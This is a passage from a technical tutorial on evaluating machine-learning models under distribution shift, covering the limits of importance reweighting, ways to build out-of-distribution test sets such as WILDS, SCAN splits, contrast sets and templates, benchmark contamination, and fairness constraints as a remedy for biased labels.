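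*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger comparison, tested ways of tuning models for a target without using its labels. The importance-weighted score had a correlation of 0.56 with accuracy on the target, against 0.98 for a score that used target labels. Models with a weighted score close to 1 had true accuracies anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0, so a developer who relied on that score alone could pick a poor model. A variant designed to vary less had a correlation of at most 0.06. These correlations pool results from many datasets, so they don't show exactly how well the scores rank models on any one of them.

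### Parts of the target with no data

Reweighting can't make up for kinds of cases that are missing from the held-out data. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey meant to cover North America that reached only people in the United States. Reweighting their answers would not make the survey represent Canadians.

Suppose a third group makes up 20% of the target but is missing from the held-out data, while the rest of the target is still split evenly between groups 1 and 2. By the earlier rule for missing cases, a weighted lead guarantees a lead on the whole target only if it exceeds 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 25 points, so model B's ten-point lead is not enough.

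The effective sample size doesn't reveal this problem, because it is calculated only from the weights of the held-out cases. In one of their harder tests, Lawal and colleagues trained models to predict the strength of concrete up to 28 days old and applied them to older concrete. The effective sample size was 60, not far below the 73 from a random split. Yet the weighted method gave no usable range for 97% of the older samples, because almost nothing in the held-out data resembled them. For the few older samples where it did give a range, the range contained the true value only 67% of the time. Across five datasets with this kind of gap, the method gave no usable range for 98% of cases.

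### Too much weight on too few cases

Even when the held-out data includes every kind of target case, it may have too few of some kinds. In the milder tests by Lawal and colleagues, the effective sample size was only 12 on a dataset about heating buildings and 7 on one about the drag on yachts. The weighted method gave no usable range for 54% of the building cases and 76% of the yacht cases. The researchers had created these shifts themselves, so they could repeat the analysis with the exact weights. The share of cases without a usable range across the six datasets then rose slightly, from 26% to 28%, so better estimates of the weights would not have solved the problem.

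The same thing can happen when the weights apply to models. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures bias in how language models respond to requests that would shift power, weights 24 models by how much people use them. One model received 40% of the weight, which left an effective number of only 5.3 models. The researchers repeated the analysis without that model to check whether their results depended on it.

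The number of cases needed grows very quickly with the difference between the distributions. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions an accurate estimate takes a sample of roughly

$$n \approx \exp\left(D(Q\|P)\right), \qquad D(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

For the two groups, D is 0.51 and its exponential is only 1.7, so the shift is mild. If the inputs instead differ in ten independent characteristics, each split 90/10 in the training data and 50/50 in the target, the formula gives about 165 cases, and for thirty it gives about 4.5 million. The formula is a rough guide to scale, but it explains why weighting can work for a table with a few columns and fail on images or text.

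Developers can make the weights less extreme by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting variance. With a power of one half, the weights in the two-group example become 0.745 and 2.236, and the effective sample size rises from 360 to 800. But group 2 now makes up 25% of the weighted data instead of 50%. B still scores higher than A, at 88.75% to 86.25%, although A's score is almost nine points too high.

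Collecting more of the rare cases is often better. Another 100 cases from group 2 would reduce the standard error of A's weighted accuracy from 2.5 points to 1.8. Getting the same improvement from data with the original mix would take about 1,000 more cases.

### Labels that are wrong or mean something else

Reweighting changes how much each case counts but doesn't change its label. In the essay example, suppose the developer knows that half of the target essays are untidy, compared with a fifth of the held-out essays, and weights the held-out essays to match. Model C, which copies the teacher's deductions for untidiness, still scores 90% against her marks. Model D, which ignores handwriting, falls from 72% to 45%. Reweighting makes the fairer model look even worse, and only new marks would fix that.

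A reweighted estimate can be wrong even when every label is accurate, if the weights leave out something that affected who entered the data. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, used replies from about 2.4 million voters to predict that Alfred Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won by a landslide. According to research cited by Sarig and colleagues, the error arose mainly because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to mail back their answers. Weighting by income would not have removed that bias, because Roosevelt's opponents could still have been overrepresented at every income level.

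You can't detect this from the weights, because they depend only on inputs. Lawal and colleagues trained models to interpret readings from a cheap air-quality sensor, using data from before December, and tested them on the following winter. At most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any one measurement, although cold weather and the sensor's age had changed what the readings meant. The weighted method gave a usable range in 32% of cases, and 95% of those ranges contained the true value. But the theory no longer guaranteed that result, and a larger change in what the readings meant could have gone unnoticed.

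### Data that nobody designed

Nickel (2024), in *No free delivery service*, argues that much of the data behind modern AI can't be used to validate models, even with reweighting. His concern is data collected passively, where developers take whatever a social system produces. For example, a film website records ratings only for the films people chose to watch, and popular films get most of them. But its developers may want to know how well a model predicts any user's opinion of any film.

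Nickel starts from the set of possible worlds, meaning all the complete tables of ratings that match the recorded ones and satisfy the developer's assumptions. Let f be a table drawn from this set, R_Q^f(h) the true target risk of model h if f is correct, and θ any estimate of that risk from the data. A setting is test-valid if, for at least one model,

$$\Pr_f\left(\left|\theta - R_Q^f(h)\right| \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

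In words, the estimate has to be within ε of the truth in nearly all the worlds that the data leaves open.

Nickel studies the assumption that the table has rank at most k, which roughly means that k underlying tastes explain everyone's ratings. He links each user to every film they rated. The k-core is the largest part of this network in which every user and film has at least k links to others in the same part. Nickel proves that if any user or film lies outside the k-core, many different tables fit the recorded ratings, and their other entries can differ without limit. If all of these tables are equally likely, no estimate of the risk is test-valid. This includes reweighted estimates, because they use the same recorded ratings.

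He tested this on MovieLens 100k, a standard dataset of film ratings, by building 100 tables of rank 50 that all matched the recorded ratings almost perfectly. For any two of these tables, the median disagreement on the missing ratings was between 23% and 49% of the full rating range. The problem also affected some groups of users more than others. If ratings have rank 60, 67% of the technicians in the dataset meet his condition for test validity, but only 14% of the homemakers do.

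Collecting more data of the same kind is an inefficient remedy. Nickel calculates that in a network of ten million users with a typical spread of activity, including a randomly chosen user once would take at least 2 × 10²¹ new records on average. He recommends instead collecting ratings that bring more users and films into the core.

The conclusion depends heavily on treating all the matching tables as equally likely. The table of people's real tastes may have a rank below 50 or 60, and a developer with good evidence of that could rule out most of the matching tables. Predicting ratings only for films people are likely to choose is also much easier than predicting ratings for every film. Nickel also accepts that a large enough random sample from the target would allow valid testing. A website could get one by asking randomly chosen users to watch and rate randomly chosen films, though many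 users would refuse.

### When to stop reweighting

A developer should stop reweighting and gather or construct new evaluation data if any of these checks fails:

1. List the kinds of target case that the held-out data lacks, and estimate their share of the target. The check fails if results on those cases could change the decision.
2. Ask someone to relabel a few dozen of the most heavily weighted cases by the target's standard. The check fails if the new labels often differ from the recorded ones.
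3. Calculate the standard error of the weighted difference between the leading models. For models A and B it is about 3 points if their mistakes are unrelated, so a lead of less than 6 points could easily be due to chance. The check fails if a smaller lead would matter.
4. Compare the effective sample size with the number of random target cases that the developer could afford to label. The check fails if the developer could label at least as many. With an effective size of 360, for instance, 400 newly labelled target cases would give a slightly more precise estimate, and it would not depend on the weights or on the assumption that the labels mean the same thing in both places.

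## Building an out-of-distribution evaluation set

When reweighting isn't enough, a developer needs evaluation data that deliberately differs from the training data. They can hold out part of their data, alter existing examples, or collect or generate new ones. Ideally, the new set would differ from the training data only in the way that matters, so that a drop in the score has only one likely cause, but no method fully achieves this.

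### Holding out whole domains

If the origin of each example is recorded, the developer can sort the data into domains, such as hospitals, years or websites, then train on some and test on the rest. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets, most of which test models on new domains in this way. They worked with experts in each field and set three criteria: the shift had to lower the performance of standard models substantially, it had to resemble one that occurs in practice, and the training data had to cover several domains, so that a model had some chance of learning what they share.

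One dataset, Camelyon17, has 455,954 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the model has to say whether each contains a tumour. Another, iWildCam, has 203,029 photos from 323 automatic wildlife cameras, and the model has to choose among 182 species labels. Koh and colleagues tested ordinary image networks on new images from the training domains and on images from new ones:

| Dataset | Measure | Training hospitals or cameras | New hospital or cameras |
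|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |

The F1 score for a species is high only if the model finds most photos of that species and is usually right when it predicts it. Macro F1 averages these scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

These results come from types of networks common around 2020, and current models may do much better. The results also don't show how often real shifts do harm, because Koh and colleagues left out datasets whose shifts caused no appreciable drop in performance. But researchers still use the method of holding out whole groups. The silver-mine study and Fomin's tests of prompt classifiers, both from 2026, held out whole phones, people and datasets.

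Holding out domains tests all the differences between them at once, so it doesn't show which difference caused a change in accuracy. It also assumes that the held-out domains resemble future ones, which is hard to judge from a few. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 8 points. A score from one new hospital will typically be about 8 points off the average for all hospitals, even if that hospital supplies a million images. Averaging scores from sixteen hospitals would reduce the typical error to 2 points. Accuracy also varies by chance between training runs. When Koh and colleagues retrained the same network, its accuracy on a held-out hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so it's worth training each model several times before comparing it with another.

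### Splitting by structure

Developers can also split data by how the examples are put together, for instance by keeping certain lengths or combinations out of the training set. This tests whether a model can recombine parts it already knows. The best-known case is SCAN, the artificial command language that the LessWrong post cites. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, wrote a grammar that forms 20,910 commands from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, then the leading design for machine translation, on several splits of these commands:

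| Split | Commands in the test set | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | Those that combine "turn left" with other words, after training on it only by itself | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | Those that combine "jump" with other words, after training on it only by itself | 1.2% |

With only the random split, the networks would have seemed to have learned the language. The last two rows probably differ because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the training data included it in many contexts, while JUMP appeared only as the answer to the one-word command "jump". Adding 32 longer commands with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 88.4%.

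The length split also kept one form of command out of the training set. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* that commands like "jump around left thrice" take 24 actions by themselves, which is too many for the training set. About 80% of the test commands include this form, so a network could fail because it had never seen the form, even if it could handle long sequences.

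A high score can also mislead. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) stopped a network from using its own earlier outputs, which raised its accuracy on SCAN's "turn left" split from 59.1% to 90.8%. When they reversed the task, so that the network had to produce a command from the actions, the same restriction lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 16.9%. They concluded that a network can do well on SCAN by translating almost word by word, without composing meanings in any interesting way.

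Models' performance on SCAN today depends on how they learn the task. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that large language models can solve it from a prompt with 8 examples of breaking up long commands and 14 of translating short ones. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a specialised model that reaches 99.59%. But in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on SCAN's own training sets, and the models scored only 12–23% on the length split and 69–79% on "turn left".

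SCAN is no longer a clean out-of-distribution test for the strongest models. It has been public since 2017, so a model trained on web data may have read the commands that a split is supposed to hold out. *COGITAO* (2025), which introduces a visual test of the same kind, notes that nobody can judge frontier models against a specific training distribution while their training data is secret.

Recent work pays more attention to how new the test combinations are. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 image models to name attributes such as size, shape and colour. They controlled how many attributes each test image had to share with its closest training image. Almost every model was perfect when the full combination had appeared in training, and none coped properly with attribute values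 it had never seen. Between these extremes, accuracy usually rose with the number of shared attributes. The choice of split can therefore change how well a method appears to generalize. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) describes a method that scores 82% on SCAN's "jump" split and on a similar split that other researchers added later, but under 52% on splits designed to make the training and test combinations as different as possible.

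In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) found that a benchmark's test set contained very little that was new. In this benchmark, a network sees 14 examples from a small invented language and must translate new expressions. A network trained on many such languages scored 95.2%, but 178 of the 200 test languages used a combination of rule forms that had appeared in training, and only one contained a new form. When Willkomm and colleagues varied the input length, accuracy fell from 98.4% at two symbols to 64.5% at eight, although both lengths occurred in training. The network scored zero on a type of rule absent from training.

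### Editing examples so that the answer changes

Training data often contains cues that predict the label by accident. A developer can test for this by making a small edit that changes the correct answer but leaves most of the cues in place. A model that relies on the cues will repeat its old answer and be wrong. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call the resulting examples a contrast set and build it as follows:

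1. List the phenomena that the task should cover, such as the order of events.
2. Draw examples from the ordinary test set.
3. Edit each one slightly so that the correct answer changes. For instance, replacing "once she was picked" with "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events.
4. Label the edited examples and record which phenomenon each one tests.

Researchers edited test examples from ten language datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes each, so a thousand would take 17 to 50 hours, but edits for a grammar task took 15 minutes each. A model that judged film reviews scored 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the edited reviews. On DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage, the leading model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2 on the edited examples.

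Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of cases in which a model gets both the original and all its edited versions right. If a task has two possible answers and each example has one edit that changes the correct answer, a model that never reacts to the edits gets half of the answers right but has a consistency of zero. If a model's errors on originals and edits were unrelated, its consistency would be the product of the two accuracies. For the film reviews that is 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, close to the actual 77.8%. For the grammar task it is 0.647 × 0.460, or 30%, but the actual consistency was 17.3%. The grammar model often predicted the same sentence structure after an edit that called for a different one, and separate accuracies for originals and edits would not show this.

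Gardner and colleagues advise the dataset's designers to write the edits themselves without looking at a model's answers, because looking would skew the set towards that model's weaknesses. They also warn that a contrast set can show that a model hasn't learned the task but can't confirm that it has, because nobody can write every possible edit.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) reports that high-performing language models do worse on FOLIO, a test of logical deduction, when a small edit changes the correct answer. The edited problem may simply be harder, so it helps to check whether the model's wrong answer was correct before the edit. If it wasn't, the model probably hasn't just repeated a familiar answer.

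### Testing one behaviour with templates

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". A developer fills the gaps from word lists to get hundreds of examples that test one behaviour, in this case negation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a tool that supports these tests, which have known answers, and two other types that need no labels. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as replacing one city with another. A directional test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a complaint shouldn't make its predicted sentiment more positive.

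Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services that rate the sentiment of text. The services failed on 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". RoBERTa, a research model with 94.8% accuracy on a standard sentiment test, failed on only 7.2%.

RoBERTa also failed 95.4% of cases like "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral, but it failed 81.8% of neutral sentences without negation too, such as "That is a private aircraft". Its training labels were only positive or negative, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral when the probability of "positive" lay between one-third and two-thirds. Most of the failures are therefore weak evidence of a problem with negation. A templated test of a feature such as negation needs a matching set of sentences without it, so that the developer can see how much the feature changes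 the failure rate.

Testing with templates also relies on short, artificial sentences triggering the same behaviour as real ones. The failure rate depends on which templates the developer wrote, so it doesn't predict how often users will see the fault. Templates are best for finding bugs. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

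### Corrupting or re-rendering inputs

Blurring a photo or adding typos to a message should not change its label. Testing a model on such altered inputs shows how much it depends on clean ones. ImageNet-C, for instance, adds noise and other corruptions to ImageNet photos, and other datasets place objects on new backgrounds. In CheckList's tests on tweets to airlines, swapping two neighbouring letters changed the prediction of Google's sentiment service 10.2% of the time.

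This method assumes that the change leaves the correct answer the same. Strong blur can erase a small tumour from a tissue image, so a model that answers "no tumour" is describing the blurred image correctly. Editing can also leave traces, such as a sharp outline around an object on its new background. To check whether these traces affect the model, the developer can cut out each object, paste it back onto its original background and test the model on the result. If accuracy falls there too, the editing itself is causing part of the drop.

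### Collecting new data under controlled conditions

If the collection method made the data unrepresentative, collecting more data the same way will repeat the problem. Gardner and colleagues make this point about researchers who rebuilt the test sets of well-known image benchmarks by closely following the original procedures. Copying the procedures was a suitable way to test whether years of reuse had inflated the scores, but it could not remove any bias in the procedures themselves.

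The developer has to change the faulty step and keep the others the same. For the blood test, that means replacing the students with healthy older men from the patients' clinic. The result isolates the faulty step only if nothing else changes, which is hard to arrange. Collecting data this way is also slow and expensive, and strict control can remove variation that the model will have to handle in use. For example, a photographer who takes every picture at noon on a clear day removes variation in light.

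### Generating examples with a model

Language models can now write evaluation data in bulk. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro edited 1,500 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset of pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. It edited each pair once towards each of the other two labels, making 3,000 new examples. Reviewers checked a random 10% by hand and judged the quality to be consistently high. If they found no errors in those 300, the rate of errors they could recognise would be below about 1% in the whole set with 95% confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

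A developer can choose the shift by describing it in the prompt, but the generator may introduce other shifts, such as its own style. Gardner and colleagues objected in 2020 that automatically editing an example to change its correct answer usually requires a model that can already do the task. This matters less now that models can do many such tasks, but it still applies to questions at the limit of their ability. The generator may also share training data and tendencies with the model under test, which could make the examples too easy. Using a generator from a different developer reduces this risk, although many models are trained on similar web text.

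### Controlled shifts and natural shifts

Edits, templates and corruptions are controlled shifts because the developer decides what changes. A new hospital or a new year is a natural shift. Koh and colleagues prefer natural shifts for judging how a model will perform in practice, because controlled ones may never occur. An early version of their paper gives the example of a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photos and tested at night, when any reasonable dataset for a real detector would include both day and night photos.

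They also argue that robustness to one shift may not carry over to another. Training on blurred images helped models with real blurry photos. But some models that withstand corrupted images do badly on images from a different dataset, and one method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images. Invariant risk minimisation is a training method that its inventors demonstrated on handwritten digits with artificial colours. In their own tests on the wildlife photos from new cameras, it scored 15.1, compared with 31.0 for ordinary training.

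The main objection to using natural shifts is that they mix several causes. In one WILDS dataset, models have to find heads of wheat in photos from different countries. The photos differ in wheat variety, growth stage, lighting and camera, so a developer can't tell from a lower score in a new country what to fix. Koh and colleagues accept that controlled shifts allow cleaner analysis.

Sometimes a developer can separate the causes by collecting every combination. Suppose a model learned from European fields with an old camera, and its score falls from 63 to 49 on North American fields with a new one. The developer then photographs both kinds of field with both cameras and gets these invented scores:

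| | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| European fields | 63 | 60 |
| North American fields | 52 | 49 |

The new camera lowers the score by 3 points and the new fields lower it by 11, so more varied fields would help more than better image processing. If the score with both changes were 40 instead of 49, the drop would be larger than the sum of the two separate drops, and testing one change at a time would not have revealed this.

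When deciding whether to release a model, a developer should give more weight to results on a natural shift that resembles how the model will be used. Controlled shifts are more useful for working out why the model failed. After fixing the cause, the developer should test the model on natural data again, because a model can pass the controlled test and still fail in use.

### Checks before trusting the set

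People should label at least a sample of the new set without seeing the intended labels. If they often disagree with those labels, a low score may come from bad examples. People should also label a sample of the original test, because the new examples may simply be harder. Gardner and colleagues did this for four of their datasets:

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
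|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (views on a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a passage refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

On the film reviews, people did about as well on both versions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the model's drop. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so harder or faulty questions could explain nearly half of the model's drop. But the samples had little more than 100 questions, so people's 6.8-point drop could also be chance.

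Language models can help screen a large set. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two of them as judges on restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited to change the opinion of the food or service. The sample deliberately included many failed edits, which most human labellers said had not changed the intended label. The judges rejected 84% of these failures, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct according to the human labels. That would be good enough for a first pass before people check the remaining edits.

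The developer should then confirm that the task is still well defined. When Bastings and colleagues reversed SCAN, some action sequences had more than one correct command. For example, "walk and jump" and "jump after walk" both produce WALK JUMP. They accepted any command that led to the right actions, because a strict comparison with one stored answer would have penalised correct outputs. The developer can also check that the task is possible. Koh and colleagues trained a wheat model on a mixture that included photos from the test countries, and it scored 63.3 there, compared with 49.6 for a model trained without them. This shows that the photos contain enough information for a better score.

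The next step is to measure how easily a classifier can tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The method is the same as for estimating importance weights, but here some separation is usually desirable. If the classifier does no better than chance, the new set may not contain the intended shift, unless the shift affects only the labels. If it does very well, the developer should find out why. For tabular data, *Machine Learning Q and AI* suggests removing features one at a time. A developer who wanted to change only the patients' ages could compare patients of the same age from the two sets. If the classifier can still tell which set they came from, something other than age has also changed.

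A test problem with new wording may still match, in substance, something anywhere in the text a language model was trained on. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's public training data for such matches. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. One match was a function that flattens nested lists, with different code from the version in the test. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches, because the filters mostly look for shared text. To find them, Spiesberger and colleagues compared numerical representations of meaning and used a language model to judge the closest pairs. A developer with access to the training data can use the same method.

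Such matches can raise scores even on test questions that have no match. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on rewritten versions of some questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at about the rate such matches occur naturally. Accuracy on the other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. In their wider experiments, the gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks. So a new evaluation set in the style of a popular benchmark may be more familiar to a model than it looks.

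The developer should also check whether building the set introduced artefacts. One way is to train a very simple model on part of the new set, using only the length of each text or the words it contains, and test it on the rest. If it predicts the labels well, the set contains a shortcut. For instance, an editor who always adds "not" to reverse a review creates one. Counting the types of example in the training and test sets can reveal other problems, such as the form missing from SCAN's length split. Including edits of similar size that leave the answer unchanged also helps, since a model that does badly on those too may be reacting to the editing.

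Finally, the developer can train one model to rely on the known fault and another on data without it. For the blood test, the first could predict illness from age alone, and the second could learn from a small set of patients and healthy men of the same age. The second model should score clearly higher on the new set. If both score about the same, either the second model has learned nothing useful or the set can't detect the fault.

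## Evaluating against idealised labels or an idealised world

New test inputs don't help if the people who label them repeat the mistakes in the training labels. Suppose that 50 of 100 job applicants are qualified, but the records wrongly list 10 of those 50 as unqualified. A classifier that judges everyone correctly scores 90% against the records, and one that copies the records scores 100%. Against the correct labels, the scores are reversed. To see which classifier is better, the developer needs idealised data, meaning evaluation data with a known fault of the training data removed. Fairness researchers have studied such data most closely, because many of their datasets record past decisions that may have been discriminatory.

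### Wrong labels and missing people

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes label bias from selection bias. In label bias, some labels are wrong, and the chance of an error depends on a person's group. For example, a widely used US health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their health needs. Less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. Selection bias could arise in the Dutch tax administration's data on benefit fraud, which relied heavily on tips from the public. If people were more likely to report foreigners than Dutch citizens for the same offence, the data contained too few Dutch offenders.

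Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, combine both faults in one model. The data on an advantaged group A is accurate, while the data on a disadvantaged group B goes wrong as follows:

1. The best possible classifier, h*, accepts a share p of each group.
2. Each person's true label differs from the answer of h* with probability η, because the features don't settle every case.
3. A qualified member of B stays in the data with probability β_pos, and an unqualified one with probability β_neg.
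4. Each qualified member of B who stays gets the label "unqualified" with probability ν.

Suppose each group has 180 people, with p = 1/2 and η = 1/3. Two-thirds of B's qualified members go missing (β_pos = 1/3), and there are no other faults:

| | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, h* accepts | 60 | 30 |
| Group A, h* rejects | 30 | 60 |
| Group B in the population, h* accepts | 60 | 30 |
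| Group B in the population, h* rejects | 30 | 60 |
| Group B in the data, h* accepts | 20 | 30 |
| Group B in the data, h* rejects | 10 | 60 |

The data now covers 300 people, and h* classifies 200 of them correctly (67%). A rival that treats A the same way but rejects everyone in B gets 210 right (70%). In the full population of 360, h* still scores 67% and the rival scores 58%. Wrong labels can also make the rival appear more accurate. With nobody missing, it would score higher than h* on the recorded labels if labellers marked more than a quarter of B's qualified members as unqualified.

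### Using a fairness rule in place of correct labels

A classifier satisfies equal opportunity if it accepts the same share of qualified people in both groups:

$$\Pr(h(x)=1 \mid y=1, A) = \Pr(h(x)=1 \mid y=1, B)$$

Blum and Stangl prove that, under certain conditions, a developer can recover h* from the biased data by choosing the most accurate classifier that satisfies this rule. In the example, h* satisfies it by accepting two-thirds of the qualified people in each group, 60 of 90 in A and 20 of 30 in B. The rates match because the qualified members of B went missing regardless of their features. The rival accepts no qualified people in B, so to satisfy the rule it would have to accept none in A either. Rejecting everyone makes 10 fewer errors than h* in B but 30 more in A.

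If r is B's share of the population, the same comparison shows that h* beats rejecting everyone when

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\left[(1-\eta)\beta_{\text{pos}}(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_{\text{neg}}\right] > 0$$

With the numbers above, this holds as long as B makes up less than three-quarters of the population. The theorem requires two such inequalities, which ensure that the labels aren't too noisy and that A is large enough.

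Other fairness rules work under fewer kinds of bias. Demographic parity requires a classifier to accept the same share of each group, whether or not its members are qualified. In the full population h* does this, but in the biased data it accepts 50% of A and only 42% of B. A developer who forced these shares to match would move away from h*. Favier and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which explains simulations that Wick and colleagues published in 2019. One model in those simulations avoided the problem by measuring the gap between groups on an unbiased, unlabelled sample. Representative inputs may therefore be enough to check demographic parity, even without correct labels.

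Equalised odds requires equal opportunity and equal false-positive rates. It works when qualified people are missing from the records, but it can fail when qualified people are mislabelled. If h* accepts a qualified member of B whom the records list as unqualified, that counts as a false positive, so h* appears to treat the groups differently.

Blum and Stangl also assume that both groups have the same true share of qualified people and that h* makes errors equally often in each. They accept that this may be unrealistic, but point to alleged crimes that are about equally common across groups yet lead to very different arrest rates. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate classifier is already fair and its lead in accuracy is robust.

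In practice, training methods don't always find the classifier they should in theory. Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, made 110 biased versions of the training data for each of four real datasets and one synthetic one, and left the test data unchanged. Many standard fairness methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias grew. Three held up well, including one that simply reweights each combination of group and label. This design takes little effort and provides a known answer to compare against, but it assumes the original records are correct, though they may have faults of their own.

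### When enforcing fairness helps on the target

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, study a simpler fault, in which the training data has the wrong proportions of each group but each model's error rate within a group stays the same. Suppose an ordinary model has an error rate R₁ on the majority and R₀ on the minority, while a model trained to treat both equally has an error rate F on each. Enforcing fairness improves overall accuracy on the target when the majority's share there is below

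$$\frac{R_0 - F}{R_0 - R_1}$$

For example, if the ordinary model is wrong on 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, and the fair model is wrong on 18% of both, the threshold is a majority share of 12/20, or 60%. If the majority makes up 80% of the target, the ordinary model's overall error is 14%, and enforcing fairness raises it to 18%.

Maity and colleagues show by counterexample that enforcing fairness doesn't always help, even when the best model for the target is itself fair. They derive the exact condition under which enforcing fairness recovers that model. For equalised odds, it is enough that the best model is fair, that error rates within each combination of group and label don't change, and that the overall share of each label is the same in the training data and the target. The groups' shares within each label can differ by any amount.

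They tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, where the task is to predict who will reoffend. They divided defendants into four groups by gender and race, and compared strict and loose versions of an equalised-odds constraint over 100 random splits. To make the target, they resampled the test data so that the four groups were equally common and the share of reoffenders stayed the same:

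| | Accuracy on the rebalanced target | Accuracy on the original test data |
|---|---|---|
| Strict constraint | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Loose constraint | 63.4% | 66.8% |

The reported uncertainty is about one point either way, so the gain of 1.8 points is modest. The experiment also left every label unchanged, so if police are more likely to catch reoffenders from one group, the resulting label errors affect both columns.

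### Ideal data always exists on paper

Developers often find that making a model fairer lowers its accuracy. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, prove that there are always ideal distributions on which this trade-off disappears. They assume that the labels are correct but that the features are noisier for the disadvantaged group, so its qualified and unqualified members are harder to tell apart. They measure how well features separate the two with Chernoff information:

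$$C(P_0,P_1) = -\min_{0<u<1}\,\log\sum_x P_0(x)^{1-u}P_1(x)^u$$

P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of features among unqualified and qualified members of the disadvantaged group. A higher value means the best classifier can make fewer errors.

In one numerical example, exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4, so the best cut-off is 2. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4, so the best cut-off is 2.5. These cut-offs reject 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2 makes these rejection rates equal but accepts more unqualified people.

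The theorem replaces P₀ with a new distribution proportional to P₀(x)^(1−w) P₁(x)^w, and chooses w so that the disadvantaged group becomes as easy to classify as the advantaged one. In the example w is −1/3, which moves the unqualified members' average from 1 to 0. If half of the group is qualified, the error rates are:

| Cut-off for the disadvantaged group | Error on the given data | Error on the ideal data |
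|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 2.3% |

The fair cut-off is worse on the given data and better on the ideal data. This result shows that such ideal data can exist mathematically, but it isn't evidence that scores would look like this if everyone had the same opportunities. Dutta and colleagues note that the ideal distributions aren't unique and suggest choosing the ones closest to the given data. This gives a definite choice, but the given data is faulty, so the distributions closest to it may not be the correct ones.

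They also suggest collecting more information about the disadvantaged group, which improves predictions about real people without requiring anyone to describe an ideal world. For example, a second test on which the group's unqualified members average 1 and its qualified members average 2 would cut the best classifier's error from 6.7% to 5.7%.

### Evidence from two sets of labels

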